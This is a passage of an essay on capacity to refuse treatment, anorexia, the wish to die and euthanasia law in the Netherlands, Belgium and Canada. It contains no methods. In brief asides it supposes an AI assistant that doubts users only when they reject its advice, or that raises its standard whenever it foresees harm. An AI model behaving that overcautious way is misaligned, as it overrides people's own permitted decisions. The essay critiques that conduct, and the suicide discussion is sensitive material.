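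Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. A patient can understand an illness well enough to repeat every fact about it, but lack appreciation because she does not believe she has it. Appelbaum names delusions and extreme denial as the most common causes of such disbelief.

None of the four abilities depends on which option she picks. Appelbaum writes that patients have the right to make "unreasonable" choices, and under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. Under the British criteria, as summarised in *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a patient must understand, retain and weigh the information, reach a decision and express it. Appreciation isn't listed separately, so British doctors have to fit a patient's disbelief in her own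 illness under one of the other criteria.

Fred passes the test easily when he chooses to ride his motorcycle without a helmet. It is less clear that he passes when he wants to drop his course after two bleak weeks. He knows the facts about the course, but if he is convinced that he will feel this way forever, he may not appreciate his situation.

Appelbaum concludes that the woman is competent if she can do all four things, even if she is depressed or mildly confused. If she can't, her doctor should first look for a cause that can be removed. Fever and sedatives can cloud a patient's thinking, and a frightened patient may manage well with a trusted friend in the room. Unless the case is urgent, Appelbaum wants at least two assessments at different times before anyone declares a patient incompetent.

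### What the MacArthur study found

American courts had long argued over whether people in psychiatric hospitals should have the same right to refuse treatment as other patients. Much of the argument was about how well psychiatric patients could make decisions, so Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) measured this in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*. They tested 75 people recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race, from the same area, and of similar age, education and occupation.

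In the test of understanding, people heard a description of an illness and its treatments and then explained it in their own words. In the test of reasoning, they recommended a treatment for an imaginary patient, gave their reasons, and solved short problems, including ones about probability. Only patients took the test of appreciation, which checked whether they acknowledged symptoms listed in their records and accepted that treatment might help.

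| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Adequate on every test taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28% | 24% | 23% | 48% |
| Depression | 5% | 8% | 12% | 76% |
| Heart disease | 7% | 0% | 2% | 88% |
| Healthy | 2% | 2% | Not tested | 96% |

Nearly half of the people with schizophrenia did adequately on every test, even though most were tested within days of admission. A diagnosis is therefore only a reason to look more closely at someone's decision. The exact percentages depend on the cutoffs Grisso and Appelbaum chose. They set them so that fewer than 5% of healthy people would score below them on understanding or reasoning, and they warn that a low score is not a legal finding of incompetence. The true rates of impairment are probably higher, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

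When the researchers went through the information again, one paragraph at a time, the average understanding score on a scale of 0 to 10 rose from 4.7 to 6.2 in the schizophrenia group and from 6.6 to 8.0 in the depression group. Some of that gain may come from hearing the material twice. An AI assistant can easily repeat an explanation and break it into parts, so it has little excuse for concluding from one muddled reply that a user can't understand.

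In both law and clinical practice, patients who refuse treatment get the most attention. Grisso and Appelbaum cite a study in which about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, while their own results suggest that between 23% and 52% of inpatients with schizophrenia are seriously impaired. Most impaired patients must therefore be agreeing to treatment, and usually nobody checks whether they are able to make that decision. Incapacity is often missed on ordinary wards too. Appelbaum describes a study of 302 medical inpatients in which as many as 48% lacked capacity, and the staff treating them had noticed only about a quarter of these cases. A patient's choice therefore largely determines whether they are tested, even though the test itself disregards that choice. An AI assistant would make the same mistake if it doubted people's judgement only when they rejected its advice.

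### Anorexia and pathological values

Anorexia nervosa is a mental disorder in which people restrict what they eat to lose weight, sometimes until they die. Some patients know the danger, accept that it applies to them, reason clearly about it and still refuse treatment, because being thin matters more to them than staying alive. *The ability to value* notes that such patients often pass the MacCAT-T, a 20-minute interview that Grisso and Appelbaum developed for clinical use.

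Some people with anorexia fail the test. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, a paper that rejects the idea that all patients with anorexia lack capacity, cites a study of 70 women with severe anorexia in which psychiatrists judged 24 to have diminished capacity and 46 to have full capacity, while the MacCAT-T gave 25 and 43. The original study, *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2016), reports that the women with diminished capacity tended to appreciate their illness less. Their diminished capacity is easy to explain, since they are wrong about a fact. It is harder to tell whether the remaining two-thirds could really decide for themselves or whether the test missed something.

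Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently had it. Many thought that the disorder makes people less able to decide about treatment because it becomes part of who they are, turns treatment into a struggle over control, makes risks hard to think about, and changes what they value. Tan, Hope, Stewart and colleagues call values that a disorder produces *pathological values*. A woman who has them can still reason well, but she reasons from priorities that her illness has produced.

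All 29 participants accepted that doctors may treat someone with anorexia against her will to save her life. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were later grateful for it. One said that people who are ill enough should get treatment "until you can make the decision". Most did not think compulsion could cure anyone whose life wasn't at risk, because recovery needs the patient's cooperation.

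Gratitude after treatment is weak evidence by itself, just as Alice's later contentment was. The interviews also couldn't include anyone who had died, and because the researchers found the women through treatment centres, they probably interviewed few who wanted nothing to do with doctors. The women who were still ill when they agreed that doctors should save a life by force provide stronger evidence, because that rule could apply to them.

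### Whose values are pathological

The capacity test is supposed to protect people from assessors who dislike their choices. If an assessor can fail a patient because her values are pathological, that protection seems to disappear. *The ability to value* calls the principle at stake value neutrality, which holds that clinicians shouldn't decide which values are correct. Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, adds that the label "pathological" comes from psychiatry, whose right to interfere is in question. Evans compares a patient with anorexia to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Both are legally competent, have held their commitments for a long time, and disagree with their doctors about what is worth dying for.

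Assessors also risk arguing in a circle if they infer incapacity from a diagnosis instead of testing for it. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that some assessors presume incapacity because the patient has anorexia, and so never engage with her reasons.

A defender of the concept of pathological values can reply that the objection confuses a value's cause with its content. The Witness's belief came from a religion, while the patient's ranking came from an illness and may go away when the illness does. This difference is real, and an assessor can point to it without saying that thinness is a bad thing to want, but it isn't enough to disqualify the patient's ranking. Ruth's wish to become a nun began in grief, and many disabled people value things they would never have cared about without their disability. The defender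 still has to explain why illness disqualifies a value when grief and disability don't. If the explanation is that this value kills the patient, the assessor is judging the value's content.

English judges have mostly asked whether patients can control their decisions. In one case collected in *Problems of Control*, the court found that a patient's "addictive illness" created a compulsion to refuse treatment. In another, the court found that an obsessive fear of gaining weight overpowered all of a woman's other thoughts. Under the Mental Capacity Act's code of practice, too, someone with anorexia may lack capacity even if they understand what will happen if they don't eat. This approach suits patients who resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Some of the people Tan and her colleagues studied had great difficulty eating or accepting treatment even when they wanted to, and a doctor who overrides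 such a refusal is acting in line with something the patient wants.

Evans emphasises that many patients are not like this, because they endorse the disorder's aims on reflection. *The ability to value* suggests making the ability to value a fifth requirement, to handle such cases without ruling on which values are right. It notes that many patients hold conflicting values, prizing thinness very highly but also not wanting to die. These conflicts seem the best place for an assessor to begin. If a woman wants to live and to see her sister's wedding, and can't say how her refusal fits with either, the assessor can point to a fault in her decision by her own standards.

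If a patient has no such conflict, has held the same ranking for twenty years and defends it calmly, both of the assessor's possible answers are uncomfortable. The interviewed women would probably say to keep her alive until she can decide. That is persuasive for a teenager in her first year of illness, because the interference is short and recovery is a real prospect. But after two decades and many admissions, a patient may never become able to decide.

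### The cost of respecting a refusal

In 2007 Kerrie Wooltorton, who had a long history of depression and suicide attempts, harmed herself and then called an ambulance. Dowie recounts that Wooltorton called because she didn't want to die alone or in pain. She refused life-saving treatment, aloud and in a written statement she had brought for when she lost consciousness. Her doctors judged that she had the capacity to refuse. They did not treat her, and she died.

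Given that judgement, the doctors did what the rule required. The rule's drawback is that if they were wrong about her capacity, nobody could correct the mistake. Treating her by force would have been a grave wrong if she was competent, but she would have been alive to object, and perhaps to change her mind. The reason she gave for calling an ambulance was consistent with her refusal, so the call need not mean that she wanted to be rescued.

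Her case also shows a weakness in how assessors may apply the four abilities. A depressed person can understand a treatment, know that she will die without it, and give clear reasons for refusing, even though those reasons all rest on her belief that her life can't improve. In the MacArthur study, depressed patients who saw no value in treatment most often said they were too sick for anything to help. That belief is often false, though sometimes true. An assessor who asks only about the emergency treatment won't hear this belief, so the questions about appreciation should cover the depression too.

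### Whether the standard should rise with the risk

Appelbaum thinks only people at the very bottom of the range of ability should count as incompetent. But he also supports a *sliding scale*, on which patients must perform better when more is at stake. Since the woman with gangrene will probably die without the operation, he would require her to perform relatively well. He says a presidential commission on medical ethics endorsed this approach, and that many experts think courts already work this way.

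The case for the scale is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If doctors wrongly accept a confused patient's refusal of a flu vaccine, she will most likely come to no harm, but if they wrongly accept her refusal of an amputation, she may die. A single fixed standard would be either too lax for amputations or so strict that it stopped thousands of people from making trivial decisions they can manage.

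Appelbaum acknowledges that some commentators object to the sliding scale, and it does have a strange consequence. Suppose the woman's abilities are middling. They would be enough for her to accept the amputation, which her doctors think is the safer course, but not to refuse it. Whether she counts as competent would therefore depend on her choice, even if she had heard the same information and thought about it in the same way. Sumner describes the right to refuse as an inextricable part of informed consent, because anyone whose consent is necessary can prevent treatment by withholding it. Under the sliding scale, the woman would lose that right if she refused the amputation, because she would then be judged incompetent.

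Someone also has to judge the risk before the scale can be applied. A surgeon will think that refusing a transfusion is the dangerous choice. A Jehovah's Witness who believes that accepting one would bar him from the afterlife will think that consenting is more dangerous and should therefore require the higher standard. If the surgeon's judgment always prevails, the test again depends on the assessor's values.

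Doctors could keep most of the benefit by checking more carefully when the stakes are higher, without raising the level of ability they require. The woman with gangrene would get a structured interview, a second assessment on another day and a psychiatrist's opinion, whether she accepted or refused treatment. This is fairer, but some patients will still be borderline after all the checks, and somebody will have to choose which mistake to risk. It seems right to let the danger of death count at that point. An AI that raised its standard whenever it foresaw harm would do so far more often, because it can foresee some harm in almost anything a person wants to do.

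### How far assessors agree

The test assumes that assessors can tell who has the abilities it requires. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and judged whether each patient was competent. Their agreement was hardly better than chance (kappa = 0.14). When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, kappa rose to 0.46, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. Appelbaum adds that there is no clear standard for checking any assessor's judgment.

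Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which also reports on the MacArthur patients, found that similar numbers of patients failed tests of different abilities, but they were not the same patients. A patient could therefore be legally competent in a state that requires only understanding and incompetent in one that also requires appreciation. The MacCAT-T and ordinary clinical judgement can also differ. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on earlier interviews by Tan's group, more patients were found to lack capacity with the MacCAT-T than with other methods in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia. Tan's group suspects that in anorexia it misses some patients who lack capacity.

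Doctors also disagree about how much a patient's values matter in judging her capacity to decide. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) used a written case to survey physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23% thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide appropriately, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Those who saw impaired capacity put more weight on pathological values. A patient's legal right to refuse treatment may therefore depend on whether her doctor accepts the disputed idea that values can be pathological.

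Language models agree fairly well with medical specialists about guardianship when given written case summaries. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) studied 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent for assessment by boards of three medical specialists. They gave summaries of the cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since overtaken, and had each model choose between full guardianship, three milder or more specialised measures, and no guardianship. The models' kappa with the boards ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and the most accurate model matched the board in 86% of cases. Recommending full guardianship for everybody would have matched the board in 66%.

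Those kappas are higher than the physicians' 0.46, but the models had an easier task. The physicians judged patients from recorded interviews, while the models read summaries in which specialists had already set out the important findings. Guardianship is also a broader question than whether someone can make a particular treatment decision.

The models did worst with people who keep some ability to run their own lives. In 27 cases, the boards recommended a measure for old age, disability or serious illness, which under Turkish law depends on the person's own request. The models' recommendations matched the boards' in only about 30% of these cases, and they mostly recommended full guardianship instead. Aydogan and colleagues give two likely reasons: the summaries didn't include whether anyone had asked for help, and the models seem to put too much weight on diagnosis. Relying on diagnosis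 reduces overall accuracy only slightly, since the boards themselves recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia, but the exceptions would lose control of their affairs. Asking a model again would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the models repeated 94% to 97% of their answers a month later.

A written case can also leave out the most important evidence. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* tested language models on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. In its sample case, a 79-year-old man with a previous heart attack develops chest pain, and his wife calls an ambulance. He is distressed but knows who and where he is, and he refuses any help. The models had to say whether the crew should take him to hospital. The answer depends largely on what he thinks is causing the pain and what he expects to happen if he stays at home, and the crew would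 have to ask him.

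## When a wish to die is a symptom and when it may be a decision

Kerrie Wooltorton's doctors had to decide whether she had the capacity to refuse treatment, not whether her wish to die was a malfunction. Someone can pass the capacity test while an illness is shaping what they want, as some patients with anorexia do, so passing it doesn't show whether a wish to die expresses a value or is a symptom.

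### Four accounts of the wish

Suppose Martin has stopped sleeping and tells his sister that he would rather be dead. The usual medical explanation is that he has a disorder, most likely depression, and that his sleeplessness and his wish to die are both symptoms of it. If so, the wish should fade as the depression lifts.

The American psychologist Edwin Shneidman, who helped found the study of suicide, emphasised a state he called constriction. A person in crisis comes to see only two options, going on in unbearable pain or dying. If Martin's business collapsed on Monday, he might be in this state without having a lasting disorder, and he might see other options by the weekend.

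*Demoralisation* develops more slowly. The psychiatrist David Kissane and his colleagues proposed it as a diagnosis in 2001 for seriously ill people who feel helpless and see no point in carrying on. Unlike most people with severe depression, a demoralised person can often still enjoy things as they happen. Martin might laugh through a film and still feel that his life has no purpose. Antidepressants might do little for him, but company or useful work might help.

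Finally, Martin's wish may be a judgement. He may have an illness that no treatment has helped, have thought about it for years, and have concluded that more life like this isn't worth having. If so, the wish itself needs no cure, though there may be plenty to do about whatever prompted it.

All four accounts could be true of different people, or of Martin at different times. Canada's Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying (2026), in *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder as the Sole Underlying Medical Condition*, quotes new guidance from the Canadian Psychiatric Association for doctors who assess requests for an assisted death. The doctors must work out whether a request comes from acutely distressing circumstances, from suicidal thinking that is a symptom, or from a reasoned wish to escape the suffering a medical condition causes. They may not assess anyone in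 an acute suicidal crisis. The quoted guidance has no separate category for demoralisation, so an assessor could easily mistake Martin's settled hopelessness for a reasoned wish. An AI assistant with one message from him has even less evidence, because a person in any of these states might type the same sentence.

### Werth's criteria and Szasz's objection

In 1995 the psychologist James Werth and Debra Cobia proposed criteria for when a wish to die counts as rational, based on their survey of American psychotherapists. The person must have an unremitting, hopeless condition, choose freely, and have gone through a sound decision process. That process includes seeing a mental health professional who can assess competence, considering the alternatives without acting on impulse, and checking the decision against one's own values. The person should also think about the effect on those close to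 them, and consult those people as well as more objective outsiders, such as doctors or clergy.

The requirement of a hopeless condition excludes few people, because it covers severe psychological pain and a quality of life that the person no longer finds acceptable, and nearly everyone who wants to die could claim one of those. Whether someone meets the criteria therefore depends mostly on how they reached the decision. The test of how they decided would exclude Martin on the Monday his business collapsed, since he can see only two options. It might not exclude him if he were demoralised, because a man who sees no purpose in anything can consider every alternative patiently and reject them all.

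Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who spent his career opposing his profession's powers, would have removed the professional from Werth's list. In *Fatal Freedom* (1999), he argues that suicide is an act, not a disease, so medicine has no authority over it. On his view, doctors may try to talk Martin out of suicide, but they may not lock him up. Szasz also opposed physician-assisted suicide, because he thought that requiring a doctor to approve a person's reasons gives more power to the doctor, not to the person.

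Szasz is right that Werth's process gives assessors a veto, and an assessor who believes that no sane person wants to die will always use it. But Szasz's rule works badly in a crisis. Mill would hold back a man who didn't know that the bridge was unsafe, and a man who can see only two options may be just as ignorant of his own situation. Szasz would leave him alone on principle, so he has to deny that a mental state can impair a decision the way ignorance does. Grisso and Appelbaum's results make that denial hard to accept.

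### What psychological autopsies can show

Professor Brian Mishara told the Special Joint Committee that over 90% of Canadians who die by suicide had a diagnosed or diagnosable mental illness. Figures like this usually come from *psychological autopsies*, in which researchers interview the dead person's relatives and friends, read any medical records, and decide which diagnosis would have fitted. Jonathan Cavanagh and colleagues reviewed 76 such studies in 2003. In studies without a comparison group, a median of 91% of the people who died had a mental disorder. In studies with one, the medians were 90% for people who died by suicide and 27% for the comparison group.

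Heidi Hjelmeland and colleagues argued in 2012 that nobody can reliably diagnose a dead person by interviewing people who knew them. Many of the diagnostic questions are about private feelings, and a brother or neighbour can only guess at the answers. Relatives are also looking for an explanation, and both they and the interviewer know how the person died, so an ordinary bad month may look like depression in hindsight. A comparison group only partly fixes this, because the families of living people have no death to explain.

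Still, hindsight probably can't explain the whole gap between 90% and 27%, and mental disorder very likely raises the risk of suicide a great deal. (Some of the link is true by definition, since suicidal thinking is a listed symptom of major depression.) A higher risk doesn't mean that the disorder produced the wish in every case, or that the person couldn't decide. Most of the depressed patients in Grisso and Appelbaum's study did adequately on every test.

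### What later survival shows

Another way to study a wish to die is to follow people who were prevented from acting on it. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) tested the common belief that such people will try again elsewhere. It followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from killing themselves at one public site between 1937 and 1971, and reports that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

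David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. In the typical study, within a year, about 16% had harmed themselves again without dying and about 2% had died by suicide. After nine years or more, around 7% had died by suicide. That is far above the rate in the general population, so survivors may still be in danger, although more than nine in ten had not died by suicide.

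These results make it hard to believe that a wish to die usually lasts until the person acts on it again and dies, and they fit the crisis account well. They are weaker evidence about what the survivors wanted, because both studies counted events, not wishes. Some of the people Seiden counted as alive may have been glad to be alive, while others may have still wanted to die but stayed alive for their children's sake.

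The two studies also provide little evidence about someone who has calmly asked for death for fifteen years. The people in Seiden's study were in a public place where somebody could reach them, and many of the hospital patients in the Owens review may not have wanted to die at all.

Even if every survivor were glad to be alive, that wouldn't show that the earlier wish had been an error, just as Alice's later contentment didn't show that her assistant had treated her well. A survivor may be glad of a life that wasn't possible at the time, because they have since met a new partner or received a treatment that nobody had yet invented. Survivors' gladness does seem to be better evidence than Alice's, since nobody trained a system to produce it. But researchers can only ask the people who lived, and those who died might have answered differently.

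The studies support delay more clearly than they support any theory of the wish to die. If most crises pass, a wait of days or weeks saves many people who would later have wanted to live. It also prolongs the suffering of a person whose wish to die is settled. That may be justified for a short wait, but the same argument can't justify making that person wait twenty years.

### The Dutch procedure

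Since 2002, Dutch law has let doctors end a patient's life at the patient's request, and it does not exclude patients whose suffering comes from mental illness. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also explain the patient's condition and prospects, and they must conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative. At least one independent doctor must then see the patient and give a written opinion. When the suffering comes from a psychiatric disorder, the review committees also expect an independent psychiatrist to be involved. The Dutch psychiatrist Sisco van Veen told the Special Joint Committee that his colleagues use Appelbaum and Grisso's criteria to assess capacity.

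Afterwards, the doctor reports the death to a regional review committee, which checks whether the doctor followed the rules. The review may make the next doctor more careful, but it can't help the patient who died.

The requirement that doctor and patient agree about alternatives matters most in psychiatric cases. The psychiatrist Jim van Os told the Special Joint Committee that a Dutch doctor can insist on trying other options first. The test in Canada is whether anything can relieve the suffering under conditions the patient finds acceptable, so in his view the patient's choice prevails there. Mona Gupta, a Canadian psychiatrist, disputed that refusing treatment is enough to qualify someone for assisted dying in Canada.

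Dutch practice is also less strict than the rule. Scott Kim, Raymond De Vries and John Peteet (2016) read the review committees' published reports on 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014. In 56% of them the patient had refused some treatment, and in 24% the doctors disagreed. Seven cases had no independent psychiatric opinion. The reports are summaries, though, and can't show whether the refused treatments would have helped.

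The Dutch review committees counted 2 psychiatric euthanasia cases in 2011, 138 in 2023 and 219 in 2024. *Euthanasia accounts for nearly 6% of Dutch deaths, report finds* (Quell, 2026) gives a total of 9,958 euthanasia deaths in 2024, so psychiatric cases made up about 2.2%. Among young people, however, mental illness probably accounts for most euthanasia. Thirty of the 219 psychiatric patients were aged 18 to 30, and Quell reports only 45 euthanasia deaths of any kind among people under 30.

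More cases could mean that doctors have become careless or that they now consider patients they used to turn away, and the counts don't show which. Van Os considers the growth a warning, though he also says that only 3% of young people's applications end in euthanasia. He estimates that ten young people would have to die by euthanasia to prevent one suicide, so nine of the ten wouldn't otherwise have killed themselves. If the estimate is right, it is a strong reply to anyone who defends the practice as suicide prevention. It doesn't answer people who defend it as a way to end suffering, because they never claimed that all ten would otherwise have died by suicide.

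### A hundred Belgian patients

Belgium also allows euthanasia for mental illness. If the patient isn't expected to die soon, the doctor must consult two other doctors, one of them a psychiatrist or a specialist in the condition, and must wait at least a month after the written request. *Who are the Belgians choosing to die?* (El Baye, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of Belgian euthanasia cases involve people whose deaths are not imminent, though many of them have physical illnesses.

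The psychiatrist Lieve Thienpont and her colleagues (2015) described what happened to 100 people who asked her for euthanasia because of psychiatric suffering between 2007 and 2011. Seventy-seven were women, and most had depression, a personality disorder or both. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests and carried out 35. Eight of the other 13 people whose requests were accepted postponed or cancelled the procedure, because knowing they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living.

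By the end of 2012, 35 of the 100 had died by euthanasia, six by suicide, one under palliative sedation and one from anorexia nervosa. The other 57 were alive.

Both sides can use these results. The eight who put off their deaths had passed a demanding assessment, yet their wish to die weakened once they no longer felt trapped. A supporter will say that the offer of an assisted death kept them alive. An opponent will say that doctors had approved the deaths of eight people who turned out to be able to live, and will ask how many of the 35 were like them. That can't be determined from the study, because it had no comparison group and covered only the patients of one psychiatrist, Thienpont, who was reporting on her own practice.

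El Baye tells a similar story about a woman in chronic pain who telephoned a right-to-die campaigner every morning in distress. One day, after doctors had accepted her request to die, her voice was so clear that the campaigner hardly recognised it. Her relief might have shown that she had made the right decision, or that she had needed somebody to believe her. Van Veen said that patients with a persistent wish to die mostly want to talk about it and don't expect a doctor to act on it immediately.

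### Why Canada kept its exclusion

Canadian law allows medical assistance in dying for adults with capacity who have a "grievous and irremediable" medical condition. Since 2021 it hasn't counted mental illness as such a condition. Parliament made this exclusion temporary and then extended it twice, most recently to 17 March 2027.

In June 2026 the Special Joint Committee recommended keeping the exclusion indefinitely. Sanjeev Sockalingam, of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, had told the committee that psychiatrists have no agreed criteria for deciding when a mental illness is irremediable. Karin Neufeld described a man who, in her view, would have met the criteria for an assisted death and who later recovered the will to live. Her story shows that assessors could approve an assisted death for someone who would have recovered, though one case can't show how often this would happen.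 Other witnesses objected to calling an illness untreatable when 41% of adults with mental illness say their needs for care are unmet or only partly met.

Witnesses also disagreed about whether doctors can tell a reasoned request from suicidal thinking. Allison Crawford, the chief medical officer of Canada's suicide crisis helpline, reported that 7% of contacts mention assisted dying. Of these people, 74% had thought about suicide in the previous two days, compared with 48% of other contacts. So the two wishes often occur together, at least among people who contact a crisis line. People who have thought about assisted dying for years and feel no urgency have less reason to contact one, but they are the people whose requests doctors would have to assess under the law.

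Gupta asked why a person who has been suicidal may have an assisted death if they have both a mental and a physical disorder, but not if they have only a mental one. Pierre Gagnon answered that suicidal thoughts are inherently part of mental illness and not of physical illness. This would justify extra care with anyone who has a mental illness, including a depressed cancer patient, but it doesn't obviously justify refusing everyone who has only a mental disorder without assessing them. Claire Brosseau, whose statement a campaigner read to the committee, has had 35 years of treatment and says that some people don't respond to it.

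On 7 October the justice minister, Sean Fraser, announced that the government would follow the recommendation (Van Dyk, 2026, *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID*). He introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October. The Department of Justice's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, *Bill C-41* (2026), cites "ongoing concerns regarding the risks of expansion" and the committee's recommendation. The bill removes the exclusion's expiry date. Magennis and Carlson (2026) point out in *Breaking down Bill C-41* that the exclusion would then last until a future Parliament changed the law. The bill also specifies that a person with both kinds of illness can't use the mental illness to meet any part of the definition.

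The same bill would allow advance requests in provinces that pass their own laws for them, so a person in the early stages of dementia could request an assisted death to take place later. Canada might then help a woman like Cuc to die based on her earlier wishes, while refusing Brosseau, who can still speak for herself. The government could reply that dementia reliably gets worse and that depression often doesn't. That difference is real, but it concerns the prognosis, not whether the wish is the person's own.

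Macfarlane (2026), in *The federal government's proposed ban on MAID for mental health is immoral*, calls it discrimination to exclude people from medical assistance in dying (MAID) when mental illness is their only reason for requesting it. He accepts that poor housing and poor care push some people towards asking for death, but argues that refusing them doesn't improve their housing or care and only makes them suffer for longer. Reuters' *Canada to exclude mental illness as sole reason for euthanasia* (2026) reports that the campaign group Dying with Dignity considers the exclusion a breach of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms and is involved in several lawsuits.

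In their *Dissenting Report*, three senators on the committee (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026) object to how it reached its conclusion. They count more than two-thirds of its 44 witnesses as public opponents of the change, and they want the Supreme Court to rule on the question. Their complaint that the witnesses offered more opinion than evidence seems fair. They go too far in saying that clinicians with experience of approving requests were absent, since Stefanie Green and Gordon Gubitz, two doctors who provide assisted deaths, testified.

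The bill isn't law yet. MPs voted 225 to 89 to send it to the House of Commons justice committee, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (19 November 2026). A Liberal MP who had chaired a committee on assisted dying agreed with Conservatives who wanted to vote on mental illness separately from advance requests. The exclusion will end on 17 March 2027 unless Parliament changes the law first.

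### Velleman's case against deferring

Most of these arguments are about whether doctors can identify a real decision to die. Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, argues that even a real decision may not deserve deference. He recalls hearing a philosopher, cigarette in hand, defend his right to live and die smoking. Velleman was about to start a year of chemotherapy, and felt insulted but couldn't say why.

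Velleman splits the usual argument for a right to die into two principles. The first is that people may shorten their lives to make them better on the whole. The second is that everyone should generally defer to a person's own judgement of what is good for them. Velleman accepts the second principle, so if Martin says that his life contains more misery than pleasure, Velleman will probably believe him. But he denies that this gives Martin a right to end his life.

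Velleman's argument starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that what is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for that person's sake. A man who hates himself may know that a holiday would be good for him and not care, because he no longer thinks he is worth caring about. Things that are good for Martin therefore matter only if Martin matters. His pleasures and pains must get their importance from a value of his own, which Kant called *dignity*. Velleman concludes that Martin can't trade himself for relief from pain, because the relief would matter only for the sake of the person he was giving up.

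Others should defer to Martin about what benefits him, because he is the best judge of that, but not about his dignity. Dignity is a value every person has, not a benefit to him, and his opinion about it carries no more weight than anyone else's. If he insists that he has no such value, he can't also demand that others accept this out of respect for him. Velleman compares the case to slavery, since hardly anyone thinks that people may sell themselves, even at a price they consider fair.

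Velleman allows some exceptions. Pain can take over someone's life so completely that they can no longer choose any aim except relief. He thinks this destroys the person's dignity, and that ending such a life may then show respect for it, as an honour guard shows respect by burning a tattered flag. He admits he doesn't know how to write a law that would separate these cases from the rest. He is also unsure whether he would use force to stop a suicide merely because he thought it immoral.

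The step from Martin's dignity to the wrongness of his choice seems the weakest. On Darwall's definition, if death would be good for Martin, then someone who cares about him has a reason to want it for his sake, which looks like concern rather than contempt. Velleman's exception also seems at odds with medical practice. He is most willing to accept the death of someone whose pain has left them in what he calls the twilight of autonomy, and least willing when the person is thinking clearly, whereas doctors who follow the capacity test do the reverse.

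He shows that a wish to die could be wrong without being a malfunction. An AI that agreed with him might oppose Martin's choice but would have no grounds for telling Martin he was ill.

### The Philosophers' Brief

Velleman was answering a brief to the US Supreme Court by the philosophers Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick, John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson, which *The New York Review of Books* printed in March 1997. They argued that people have a right to make the most personal decisions for themselves, including how to die. Velleman quotes their view that each person may live and die by "his own convictions about why his life is valuable".

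They added that American patients may already refuse life support, knowing that they will die. They saw no good moral reason to let a doctor stop a machine because the patient wants to die, but forbid the doctor to help a similar patient die who doesn't depend on a machine. The Court disagreed and upheld the state bans.

The six accepted that states may guard against decisions to die that are impulsive, pressured or uninformed. They also allowed that a state might refuse help in dying to people who aren't terminally ill, on the grounds that most of them would later be grateful. Velleman cites the philosopher Felicia Ackerman's objection that the brief's arguments, if sound, apply to every competent adult and not only to the terminally ill.

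Ackerman seems right about this. A forecast that most people would be grateful is a good reason to make everyone wait, but a poor reason to refuse forever the minority who wouldn't be. An AI could try to avoid this problem by predicting each person's gratitude separately, but nobody could check its predictions about the people who died. Seiden's results couldn't supply those predictions, because they are about survival, not gratitude.

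### Whether a society can both prevent and assist

Some psychiatrists told the Special Joint Committee that their profession can't coherently prevent suicide in one patient and help another with the same suffering to die. This objection is harder to answer where doctors can detain people. Many countries allow doctors to detain someone who has a mental disorder and is a danger to themselves. England's Mental Health Act 1983 allows this even when the person has the capacity to decide. An English doctor could therefore detain Martin, who has that capacity, because of a wish that a Dutch doctor might help him fulfil.

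Defenders reply that the two practices are for different people. Doctors detain someone in a crisis because the wish will probably pass, and they consider helping someone else die only after years of treatment. This is a good answer if doctors detain the person only long enough to find out what kind of wish it is, as the soft paternalist does at Mill's bridge. But a state that keeps a capable person in hospital because of a wish that has lasted for a decade needs another justification, such as Velleman's appeal to dignity or the harm to the person's family. Szasz would have abolished both practices.

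### Which features count as evidence

People who think that some wishes to die are decisions look for much the same features as people who think that the wish is a symptom. They interpret them differently:

| Feature of the wish | If some wishes are decisions | If the wish is a symptom of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A wish that has lasted for years is unlikely to be a passing crisis | A chronic illness can produce the same symptom for years |
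| Stability | The same answer in good weeks and bad suggests a settled view | A change of mind shows that part of the person wants to live, while a steady answer may only reflect steady illness |
| Response to treatment | A wish that survives good treatment may be a judgement | A wish that survives treatment may need a different treatment |
| Reasons | True, relevant reasons that fit the person's values count in favour | Hopelessness can supply reasons that sound sensible, so the beliefs behind them need checking |

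Szasz would require none of these features, because he didn't think anyone needs to qualify. Velleman cares about the person's reasons, mainly whether they want relief from a bad life or can no longer live with dignity.

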